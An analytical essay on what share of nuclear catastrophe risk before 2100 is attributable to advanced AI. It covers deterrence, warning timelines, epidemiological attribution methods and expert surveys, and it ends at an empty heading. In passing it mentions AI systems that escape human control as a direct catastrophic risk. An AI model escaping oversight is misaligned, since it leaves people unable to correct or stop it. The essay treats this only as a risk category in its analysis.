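# How much of this century's nuclear war risk runs through advanced AI

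## Nuclear deterrence and the places where AI could affect it

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states can make that threat: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. New START, the treaty that capped those two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 and has not been replaced.

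Deterrence depends on what a state's sensors can find and how quickly its leaders have to act on that information. AI may change both, and it may also change states' reasons for going to war.

### How deterrence works

A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker that can first destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Strategists therefore give most weight to second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing a nuclear attack. Retaliation with even a few dozen warheads would destroy the attacker's largest cities. When both sides face that prospect, neither gains by striking first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction.

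The number of warheads that would survive an attack therefore matters more than the total. The United Kingdom has about 225 warheads against Russia's 4,400, but its deterrent depends on the roughly 40 carried by the one submarine it has on patrol at any given time.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear weapons also limit what strong states can extract from weaker ones. On this view, which goes back to the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, a contest between nuclear powers depends less on which is stronger than on which will run the greater risk. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited leverage over matters that Russia considers vital, because Russia can always raise the danger of escalation. A state that lost its second-strike capability would lose that protection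 too.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the same programme, described three ways a state could lose its ability to retaliate. A rival could carry out a counterforce strike, an attack aimed at destroying the state's nuclear forces before it can fire them. Strategists call a strike that destroys all of them a "splendid first strike". The rival could instead disable the networks that carry the order to launch. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory missiles. These methods can also work together, since a defence too weak to stop a full salvo might stop the few missiles that survived a counterforce strike.

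If a state's leaders believe that a rival could disarm them, even wrongly, they have a reason to launch their nuclear weapons early in a crisis, before those weapons are destroyed. The rival, knowing this, has a reason to launch even earlier. Specialists use the term strategic stability for the opposite situation, in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first.

### Silos, submarines, trucks and bombers

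States protect their weapons in different ways, and each way buys something at a price.

Silos are hardened underground launch tubes, and their main advantage is speed. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, the US launch process takes about two minutes for a land-based missile and twelve for a submarine-launched one. But silos do not move, and every rival knows where they are. Many modern missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a separate target, and Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can destroy up to ten silos. A leader who depends on silos may therefore feel pressed to launch before the incoming warheads land. The United States has made its silos a slightly less attractive target by putting a single warhead on each of its 400 silo missiles, so an attacker must use at least one warhead for every one it destroys.

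Submarines give up some of that speed for concealment. Specialists generally regard them as the most survivable nuclear forces, though whether AI will make them easier to find is disputed. Winter-Levy wrote that one boat could carry up to 200 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the average number on each American missile implies roughly 80 to 100. Keeping a boat permanently at sea is hard on crews. British patrols have reportedly lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, as overhauls of the ageing fleet have run late. Submarines can also alarm the other side, because a missile fired from close to a coast arrives much sooner than one from another continent.

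Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles along roads and hide under netting, beneath bridges or in tunnels. Russia and China rely on them heavily. The United States has none, according to Winter-Levy, because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highway.

Bombers are slow, but they can leave their bases during a crisis and, unlike ballistic missiles, can be called back. They are exposed on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, and the fleet fell from about 67 aircraft to about 60.

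The table gives the estimates of Kristensen and Korda for January 2026. The figures for the smaller and more secretive arsenals are rough.

| State | Stockpiled warheads | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 intercontinental, in silos and on trucks | 13 | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 intercontinental, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
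| China | 620 | 775, including 320 in new silo fields and 300 medium-distance launchers, a third of them nuclear | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | None | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | None | 4 | None until the early 2030s |
| India | 190 | 88 | 3 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | None | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | 5 diesel boats that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | About 50 |
| North Korea | About 60 | Many types, from short-range to intercontinental | None operational | None known |

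Nuclear states differ as much in the readiness of their weapons as in their hardware. Pakistan stores its warheads separately from its launchers, and Israel probably does the same. China long did so for its whole arsenal and still does for most of it, although Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 Chinese warheads are now with operational forces. Separate storage makes a hasty launch difficult, but it also makes a state more anxious about surprise attack, since an enemy might destroy the warheads before they leave the depot.

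### From warning to launch order

Nuclear forces depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect attacks, decide on use and pass on orders. The American version has grown piecemeal since the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard it has to meet as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order. These two requirements are in tension because most things that make a launch more certain also make a mistaken one easier.

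The best documented case of attack warning is how the United States would detect a Russian missile attack. Infrared satellites would pick up the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places including Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track the missiles in mid-flight. Both countries want two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before they treat it as real. Crews at the warning centres would judge whether the signals made sense. If the alarm stood, the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders would join an emergency conference.

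Officers brief the president on the attack and the options for responding. An aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly holds prepared war plans. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. To give the order, the president reads out identifying codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon and US Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces, then send coded messages to the crews in silos, submarines and aircraft.

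A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. NTI estimates that, after allowing for the launch process, at most 18 to 28 minutes remain for everything else. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would get less than 10 of those minutes, while NTI, in a separate timeline, allows two or three at best. The estimates differ because nobody knows how long it would take to confirm the attack and convene the call.

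That deadline applies only if the president wants to launch on warning, which means firing in response to sensor reports of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. (American planners use the term "launch under attack".) The president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive and bombers might already be in the air. A secure second-strike capability therefore provides time as well as safety. Critics of prompt launch argue that the United States should give up the option because its warning systems have produced false alarms. Defenders of the option reply that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that keeping both options strengthens deterrence. Congress was concerned enough to request a study of ways to give the president more time to decide, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out in *Presidential Decision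 Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

Other nuclear states have different timelines for detecting and responding to an attack. China appears to be moving towards launch on warning. According to the US Defense Department, its satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles would have much less distance to cover and their leaders less time to think.

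### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Nuclear use is deliberate when the leader who orders it is right about whether a nuclear attack is already under way. The leader might want to halt a conventional invasion, frighten an enemy into ending a war, or destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. Russia and the United States reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first, while China has pledged not to.

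Inadvertent nuclear war is war begun by a state that wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack. The order is valid, and the chain of command works as designed. Accidental use happens without a valid order, when a technical fault or an unauthorized person launches or detonates a weapon.

Writers on escalation draw these distinctions differently. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer call escalation inadvertent when a state did not foresee that its own actions would cross a rival's threshold. In May 2025, for example, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. If Pakistan had answered with a nuclear weapon, Chernavskikh and Palayer would presumably class that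 as inadvertent escalation by India. On the narrower definition, the nuclear use would have been deliberate, since Pakistan would have known that no nuclear attack was under way.

Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. A leader who strikes to forestall an attack that was never coming has made a deliberate choice based on a false belief. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better sensors help against false warnings but not against a leader who understands the situation and decides to fire.

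### What "advanced AI" covers

"Advanced AI" covers both software already in military use and systems that do not yet exist. Militaries already use decision-support systems, which combine data from many sources, pick out threats and may recommend a response. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, has published an analysis of deterrence that considers artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people in every cognitive field.

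Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Unlike AGI, which is defined by its abilities, it is defined by its effects, so one could arrive well before the other. Electricity took decades to spread through industry, and a very capable AI system might also need years of new equipment, training and reorganisation before it changed what armies can do.

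In late 2026, the strongest AI models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Transformative AI has not arrived. The models are still much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended work, so people disagree about how close the models are to AGI.

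Much less of this seems to have reached nuclear forces, though secrecy makes it hard to be sure. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems, and that analysts assume it mainly does support work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Analysts also assume that AI has largely not affected launch authority and targeting.

AI can affect nuclear weapons systems without being part of them. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), AI in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons (Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is the usual example) and AI in ordinary military equipment. The last category is the broadest, because conventional and nuclear forces share so much. For example, the same American satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear missiles, so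 a cyberattack on them in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. AI could also have an effect without being used in military equipment at all, if one country's lead in the technology frightens another into war.

### The channels

A channel is one route by which AI changes the probability of nuclear war. The main candidates are:

- errors or improvements in nuclear warning and NC3;
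- faster conventional operations, and AI advice to leaders in a crisis;
- better means of finding, disabling or intercepting retaliatory forces;
- riskier nuclear postures, such as launch on warning, in states that fear a rival's AI;
- shifts in power that lead to a great-power war, or to a preventive attack, made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, on an AI project;
- uses of AI that make war less likely, for instance in verifying arms agreements.

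Some of these may be negligible, and the last works in the opposite direction from the rest. Anyone who can put a rough number on each, and say how much evidence supports it, can estimate how much of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe before 2100 would be absent if AI made no further progress. A nuclear catastrophe here means that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years.

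## What it means to attribute nuclear risk to AI

Suppose that in 2041 two nuclear-armed states are close to war. One of them uses AI software to sort the data from its early-warning satellites. The software falsely reports a missile attack, the officers on duty believe it, and the president orders a launch. Should we attribute the resulting war to AI?

If AI warning software raises a false alarm that leads to nuclear war, AI caused the war in the sense that it was a link in the chain of events. But an older program might have raised the same false alarm, in which case the war would have happened without AI. A separate question is whether anyone working on AI could have prevented the war, for instance by writing stricter testing rules for warning software. An estimator has to pick one of these meanings before starting, because they can give very different numbers.

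### Presence, dependence and prevention

Counting every war in which AI is present gives a large but fairly useless number. Epidemiologists often picture the causes of a disease as slices of a pie. A complete pie is a set of conditions that together produce the disease, and removing any slice stops that pie from causing it. *The causal pie model*, a paper that applies the idea to evolutionary biology, gives the example of a household lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so the system contains "500% causality".

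A nuclear war has many necessary parts. If armies keep buying AI, it may become part of every military decision. Attributing to AI every nuclear war in which it was present would then put its share of the risk at 100%, whether or not it had made war more likely. Some forecasters quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) already find it hard to imagine a catastrophe that doesn't involve AI.

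Asking whether a nuclear war would have happened without AI is a stricter test than asking whether AI played a part in it. *Unraveling Causality*, a 2025 review of methods in epidemiology, separates the question "what if?" from the question "why does it happen?", and only answering the first shows how much safer the world would be without some cause. The two questions can have different answers when there is a backup cause, a situation that *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* analyses. For example, a state might adopt launch on warning because it fears that a rival's AI will find its mobile launchers. If the rival's new conventional missiles would have led it to the same decision anyway, AI contributed to the decision but did not change it.

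Whether AI causes a war is a separate question from whether work on AI could prevent it. AI might cause a war that no AI researcher or regulator could have stopped, because the decisive system belonged to a secret foreign programme. Work on AI might also help officers recognise an ordinary radar fault, preventing a war that AI had no part in causing. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* (2023), Aird and Aldred make the rough guess that better detection of nuclear launchers and submarines is medium to high in importance but only medium to low in "steerability", meaning how far well-intentioned people could influence the technology.

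The AI share is the part of total nuclear risk this century that would be absent without further AI progress. It measures the size of the problem, but a funder would also need to know how much of the problem anyone can fix. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, quote an earlier reviewer's complaint that such shares are "meaningless" without a proposed intervention. That seems too strong, since a large share is a reason to look for interventions, but it is a fair warning against treating the share as a measure of how much risk funding could remove.

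### Which world to compare with

"Without AI" could mean a world that never had AI, or one in which AI stays as capable as it was in 2026. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, a paper on public health statistics, defines the share of risk attributable to a factor as the average risk in the actual world minus the average risk in a chosen alternative, divided by the actual risk. The share attributed to AI therefore depends on the alternative chosen, even when the actual risk is the same.

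The share of nuclear risk attributed to AI depends on the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a nuclear catastrophe before 2100 is 12% with AI progress as expected, 9% with AI frozen at its 2026 level, and 8% if AI had never existed. AI's share is then 25% (3/12) measured against the freeze and 33% (4/12) measured against a world that never had AI. But if today's AI already helps to weed out false alarms, a world without any AI might be more dangerous than the frozen one. If the risk in that world were 10%, for example, AI's share measured against it would drop to 17% (2/12).

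The frozen world is the better comparison for most purposes, because governments and companies can still affect what comes after the models of 2026, which nobody can uninvent. Erren and Morfeld raise a related objection to an estimate of how many British cancers are due to night work. The estimate compared Britain with a "utopian" society that had no shift work.

Under an AI freeze, armies would presumably keep adopting existing models, so an accident in 2035 involving 2026-grade software belongs to the baseline, not the AI share. Sensors, missiles and drones would also keep improving. If better sonar would have exposed submarines by 2060 anyway, the AI share includes only wars that happen because AI exposed the submarines sooner.

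The estimator must also imagine that the freeze happens without any political cause. A real freeze would probably require an agreement between the United States and China, and two countries that could agree on that would be less likely to fight. The lower risk would then be partly due to their better relations.

### Risk factors and direct risks

*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes existential risks, meaning human extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential, from existential risk factors, which are conditions that raise the overall danger but may not be existential threats by themselves. Conditions that lower the danger, such as peace between great powers, are existential security factors. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that people usually sort existential risks by what does the final damage, such as an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear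 war, and that this leaves out risk factors.

Great-power war is Ord's main example of a risk factor. Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and estimates that it would be about a tenth lower if the great powers did not fight each other. Great-power war therefore contributes around 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the specific risks in Ord's book. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at only about 0.1%.

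AI can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. An AI system that escaped human control and killed people would be a direct risk. AI that makes a nuclear exchange more likely is a risk factor, because nuclear weapons would cause the deaths. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that nuclear weapons are probably the source of risk most affected by heightened tension between states, and that an AI arms race that turned military would make a first strike more likely.

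In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) doubt that autonomous weapons will cause a global catastrophe (their threshold is a million deaths across several regions) in the near term, because of the weapons' cost and the limits on how many anyone could produce. They see considerably more potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. If they are right, a list of AI dangers that includes only direct risks would omit the larger military risk.

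### The attributable fraction

Ord's tenth is an example of what epidemiologists call an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear along with a cause. The simplest version needs only the relative risk (RR), which is the probability of the outcome with the factor present, divided by its probability without the factor:

**attributable fraction = 1 − 1/RR**

If AI progress raises the probability of nuclear catastrophe from 10% to 12.5%, the relative risk is 1.25 and the fraction of the risk attributable to AI is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. This is less than the 25% increase in risk because the extra 2.5 points are divided by the new total rather than the old risk. The gap grows with the size of the effect, so a factor that doubles the risk, a 100% increase, accounts for half of it. If AI makes war less likely, the relative risk is below 1 and the fraction is negative; a relative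 risk of 0.8, for instance, gives −25%.

Some factors may never turn up. AI might never become good enough to find submarines at sea, for example. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* sets out a formula from 1953, named after its inventor, Levin, that allows for this. Here p is the probability that the factor is present:

**attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))**

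Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI exposes submarines, and that this would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 1.5. (Both numbers are invented.) If the risk without exposed submarines is 1, the average risk is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. The excess is 0.2, which is about 17% of the average risk.

Wars are more common in the futures with exposed submarines, so those futures make up 40% of all futures but half of the futures with a war. The fraction for a factor that is certainly present, 33%, applies to that half, which gives 17%. Multiplying 33% by 40% is quicker, but the result, 13%, is too low. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* credits the method that starts from the cases, here the futures with a war, to the epidemiologist Miettinen.

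The formula also works in reverse, which helps in judging other people's estimates. If the chance of a great-power war is one in three, Ord's estimate of a tenth implies a relative risk of about 1.33. Such a war would have to raise existential risk by only about a third, which does not seem too high.

Epidemiologists can count thousands of patients, but there is only one twenty-first century, so the "cases" here are possible futures, weighted by judgement. Timing also complicates attribution. Erren and Morfeld point out that everyone dies eventually, so removing a cause of death only postpones it. Similarly, when the yearly risk of war is high, removing AI's contribution would often only postpone a war. If AI raises a yearly risk of 0.1% by a quarter, it accounts for about 19% of the risk over the 74 years to 2100, close to the 20% that the simple formula gives. If the yearly risk starts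 at 1%, the same proportional increase accounts for only 13%, because many of the futures in which AI causes a war would have had one later in the century anyway.

### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Suppose the risk of nuclear catastrophe before 2100 is 10%, and that AI progress and a war over Taiwan can both contribute to it. This table splits the 10 percentage points according to which causes are necessary for the catastrophe. The numbers are again invented.

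| What the catastrophe needs | Percentage points of risk |
|---|---|
| Both AI progress and a Taiwan war | 4 |
| A Taiwan war only | 3 |
| AI progress only | 1 |
| Neither | 2 |

Without AI progress, nuclear risk would fall by five of its ten points, so AI's share is 50%. Without a Taiwan war, it would fall by seven points, so the war's share is 70%. The shares add up to 120%, although removing both causes would eliminate only eight points. Four points count towards both shares because removing either cause would prevent those catastrophes. Attributing half of nuclear risk to AI is therefore consistent with attributing most of it to a Taiwan war.

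Other excessive totals do come from bad arithmetic. Erren and Morfeld imagine two harmful exposures that never affect the same person. One reaches 20% of the population and doubles the risk of disease, and the other reaches 30% and triples it. Levin's formula, applied to each separately, gives 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54.2% together. Yet eliminating both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases, because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total. With all the cases in the denominator, the shares are 11% and 33%, which add up to the correct 44%. Anyone who calculates a separate share for each AI channel can make the same mistake. Adding up the extra risk from all the channels first, then dividing once by the total risk, avoids it.

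Sometimes people want shares that always add up, for instance to divide responsibility. Erren and Morfeld recommend a method by Eide and Gefeller that averages each cause's effect over the possible orders of removing the causes. In the Taiwan example, removing AI first eliminates five points and removing it second eliminates one, for an average of three. The Taiwan war averages five, so the two add up to the correct total of eight. AI's averaged share is therefore 30%. But a freeze on AI would still cut the risk by 50%, so the averaged share is the wrong figure for deciding whether a freeze is worthwhile.

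### News of an event and the effect of causing it

In his thought experiment about great-power war, Ord asks how your estimate would change "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Strictly, this is a question about the effect of new information. Learning that the great powers will stay at peace would also suggest that they had settled their worst disputes and perhaps learned to cooperate on other dangers, which may account for some of the missing tenth. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord draws the distinction for climate change. Cuts in emissions lowered the risk, whereas better estimates of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide only revealed that the risk had been lower all along.

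In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), the blogger Anders_H gives an example in which an election result is evidence about the risk of a nuclear attack but has no effect on it. Hillary Clinton is running against Jeb Bush, and electing either one would leave the probability of a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States at 2/7. But only Kim Jong Un would attack, and Clinton happens to win more often in the futures where he stays in power. The probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 given that Clinton wins and 1/4 given that Bush wins. A voter who mistook the difference for an effect of the election would choose Bush to reduce the risk, although electing him would not reduce it.

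Forecasts conditional on AI progress can also misstate how much AI adds to nuclear risk. Forecasters might put the risk of nuclear war this century at 12% if AGI arrives by 2050 and 8% if it does not. AI may explain the gap, but so may a bitter rivalry between the United States and China, which would both speed up AI and make war more likely. The comparison can also make AI look safer than it is. A nuclear war in 2035 would wreck data centres and chip factories and could delay AGI past 2050, so the 8% would include the risk of wars that prevented AGI by then.

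One remedy is to ask about the risk with and without AI progress at each level of rivalry, then average across the levels. This works in the Korean example, where the probability of attack is 1/2 if Kim stays and zero otherwise, whoever wins the election. But real forecasts involve many background conditions, and each one multiplies the number of questions. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight discusses the same problem in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) and recommends treating conditional forecasts like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to consider sceptically. That seems right for forecasts about AI too.

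### Counting the same war twice

Estimates of AI risk and estimates of nuclear risk can both include nuclear wars that depend on AI progress, so adding the two can count the same wars twice. Suppose the risk of nuclear catastrophe is 10%, the risk of AI-related catastrophe is 12%, and two percentage points of each come from the same wars. The sum is 22%, but the true total is 20% (ignoring futures with two separate catastrophes). Adding Ord's 1.7 points for great-power war to his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk would be the same mistake, because the total already includes them.

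Double counting can also distort budgets. Ord proposes that when risks are equally easy to reduce, the world should divide its spending in proportion to their contributions to the total. A funder who applied that rule to overlapping categories would set aside money twice for the same wars. Similarly, if an AI safety group and a nuclear security group each take full credit for removing the same two points of risk, a donor who adds up their reports will believe the world is four points safer.

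The overlap is harmless when the estimates are used separately. A nuclear specialist studying what might start a war should include AI, and an AI specialist studying what harm AI might do should include nuclear war. Both can count the shared two points in full. Anyone who needs a total can list those points separately: eight for nuclear catastrophes without AI, ten for AI catastrophes without nuclear weapons, and two for catastrophes involving both.

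## What experts and forecasters have estimated

Estimating AI's share of the risk requires an estimate of the total risk of nuclear catastrophe, and several groups have asked experts and skilled forecasters for one. These groups asked much less about how AI changes that risk, so most of the AI figures below are inferred from answers to related questions.

### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of this kind. They recruited 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of 401 members of the public.

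Forecasts varied widely around these medians. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. Participants with low forecasts cited the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 and the number of cities an attacker would have to hit to kill 10 million people. Those with high forecasts cited Russia's leadership, collapsing arms treaties and the risk of misunderstanding in a crisis.

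The typical participant spent nine hours on the survey's two rounds, but some of the reasoning was shaky. One person reached 3% by adding the chance that a depressed leader would launch to the chances of accidents and terrorism. Another assumed about one close call a year, one of which would end in catastrophe over the next 20 years, and answered 5%. That seems to be a yearly figure given as the answer for the whole period.

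It is unclear which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within about six months. Because these forecasts can't be checked until 2045, Williams and colleagues used a partial test: they asked everyone to predict the median expert's answer. The third of experts whose predictions were worst gave a median forecast of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the best third. Many of the highest forecasts therefore came from experts who misjudged their colleagues' views. But experts who were good at predicting their colleagues' answers to shorter-term questions tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe, so the test doesn't clearly favour the low forecasts.

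The sample was also lopsided. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, and very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia.

### What the answers imply about AI

The closest Williams and colleagues came to asking how much AI adds to nuclear risk was a question about a policy for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom). These states would write a joint framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), then agree to a moratorium on only the uses it identified as high-risk. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%.

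The table lists that answer with others related to AI. Each number is the forecast assuming the policy or event, divided by the participant's original forecast, so 0.80 means the forecast was 20% lower. The brackets show the range of the middle half of the answers.

| Policy or event | What participants estimated | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework and moratorium on high-risk AI in NC3 | Causal effect | 0.80 (0.60–0.96) | 0.93 (0.83–0.98) |
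| All declared nuclear states say humans will control launches | Effect of the news | 1.0 (0.9–1.0) | 1.0 (0.9–1.0) |
| Two or more nuclear states ban cyberattacks on each other's NC3 | Effect of the news | 0.9 (0.8–1.0) | 1.0 (0.9–1.0) |
| Missile submarines become easier to detect | Effect of the news | 1.1 (1.0–2.0) | 1.0 (1.0–1.1) |
| Nuclear systems become more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats | Effect of the news | 1.0 (1.0–1.7) | 1.1 (1.0–1.2) |
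| Nuclear and conventional systems become more intertwined | Effect of the news | 1.1 (1.0–1.7) | 1.0 (1.0–1.2) |

Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what each policy would cause, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the state of the world. For events, they asked how the forecast would change if the participant knew the event would happen, so those answers do not isolate the event's causal effect.

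Participants may not have distinguished between how much news of an event should change their forecast and how much the event itself would change the risk. The median expert said that news of an arms control agreement between Russia and the United States or NATO would lower the forecast by 20%. A smaller group of experts also gave a median of 20% for the causal effect of a treaty to replace New START. The news should normally lower the forecast by more than the causal effect alone, since it would also be a sign of better relations. Some participants defended their answers on the AI policy by saying that its adoption would show the great powers cooperating, which is close to what the instructions told them to leave out.

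The share of nuclear risk that experts attribute to AI in NC3 could be more or less than a fifth. It could be higher than the policy's effect because the policy leaves out four nuclear states and permits lower-risk uses. But the policy would also stop dangerous uses of existing models, which belong to the baseline, not the AI share, so the share could instead be lower.

The experts were also fairly generous to all the policies. They credited ratification of the nuclear test ban with a 10% cut in risk, although every nuclear state except North Korea has refrained from testing since the 1990s. If the six general policies are treated as independent, the experts' median estimates combine to a cut of about 65%, but when Williams and colleagues asked about all six together, the median expert said 50%. Overlap between the policies may explain some of that gap. The superforecasters' six medians,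 however, combine to a cut of 36%, which is lower than their joint estimate of 42%.

The two groups also disagree about how a nuclear war would start, which probably explains part of the difference between 20% and 7%. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030 and a 1% chance of a deliberate one. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1% and 0.5%. If each probability is weighted by how much the detonation would raise the forecast of catastrophe, inadvertent and deliberate use matter about equally to the experts, while deliberate use matters about 11 times as much as inadvertent use to the superforecasters. Safer AI in warning systems mostly prevents mistakes, so it would do little to reduce the overall risk if a nuclear war is much more likely to start deliberately.

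The published results show no participants who thought the AI policy would increase the risk, partly because Williams and colleagues treated such answers as errors during data cleaning unless the participant explained them. A few participants did suggest in writing that the policy might raise the risk, and one argued that AI could make nuclear weapons safer. The survey is therefore weak evidence that AI in NC3 has no benefits.

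### Submarines and wars

According to the study's main text, the median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became more detectable. In the appendix's more detailed results, the median expert would raise the forecast by 10% (a factor of 1.1), while the median superforecaster would leave it unchanged. The median expert gave a 25% chance that submarines would become more detectable by 2030. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that more detectable submarines account for only about 3% of the total risk.

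That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the event was fairly mild and the question only ran to 2030. The event would count if a panel of experts judged that the Chinese, Russian or American submarine fleet had become significantly less reliable for retaliation. The instructions suggested that a fall to about 75% of earlier confidence would be enough. It would be a much bigger change if one state could find all of another's submarines at once. Even for the milder event, a quarter of the experts would at least double their forecast.

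The possibility of war changed the forecasts much more. The median forecast of catastrophe in both groups would roughly triple if a conflict between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and would multiply their forecast of catastrophe by 2.3 if it happened.

These answers suggest that AI could matter more by affecting the chance of war than by affecting any weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress raised the chance of an invasion of Taiwan from 25% to 30%, and that the whole association between invasion and catastrophe is causal. On the experts' medians, the total risk would rise by about 9%, which is more than they implied for submarines. But Williams and colleagues did not ask whether AI would make such a war more likely, nor did they ask about AGI or a race to build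 it.

### Why the LEAP figures are not about nuclear war

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys run by the Forecasting Research Institute, produced a much larger estimate. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median AI expert attributed about 67% of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant.

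The institute calculated these figures by asking each expert for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe and of a catastrophe from any cause, dividing the first by the second, and taking the median of the ratios. In the rapid scenario, the median forecasts for 2100 were 10% for an AI-related catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause.

The 67% and 30% figures cover every kind of catastrophe, including engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control, so neither is an estimate of AI's share of nuclear risk. The institute's summary has no separate figure for nuclear war. A catastrophe in LEAP also has to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, so a nuclear war that killed 100 million would not count.

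There is a further problem even for catastrophic risk as a whole. The ratio measures how much of the risk experts described as AI-related, and not how much would disappear if AI made less progress. The published medians allow a rough comparison. In the slow scenario, AI-related risk is 2% by 2100, which at 30% of the total implies a total of about 7%. Moving from slow to rapid progress then raises the total from 7% to 15%, so the faster progress accounts for about 55% of the risk in the rapid scenario, and not 67%. (This mixes medians from different people, so it is only approximate.)

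The same arithmetic leaves about five percentage points of risk unrelated to AI in both scenarios, so the experts apparently did not expect AI progress to have much effect on the catastrophes they classed as unrelated to AI. If they considered nuclear wars caused by AI, they presumably counted them as AI-related, but the published figures do not show how much of the AI-related risk came from such wars.

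### Earlier forecasts

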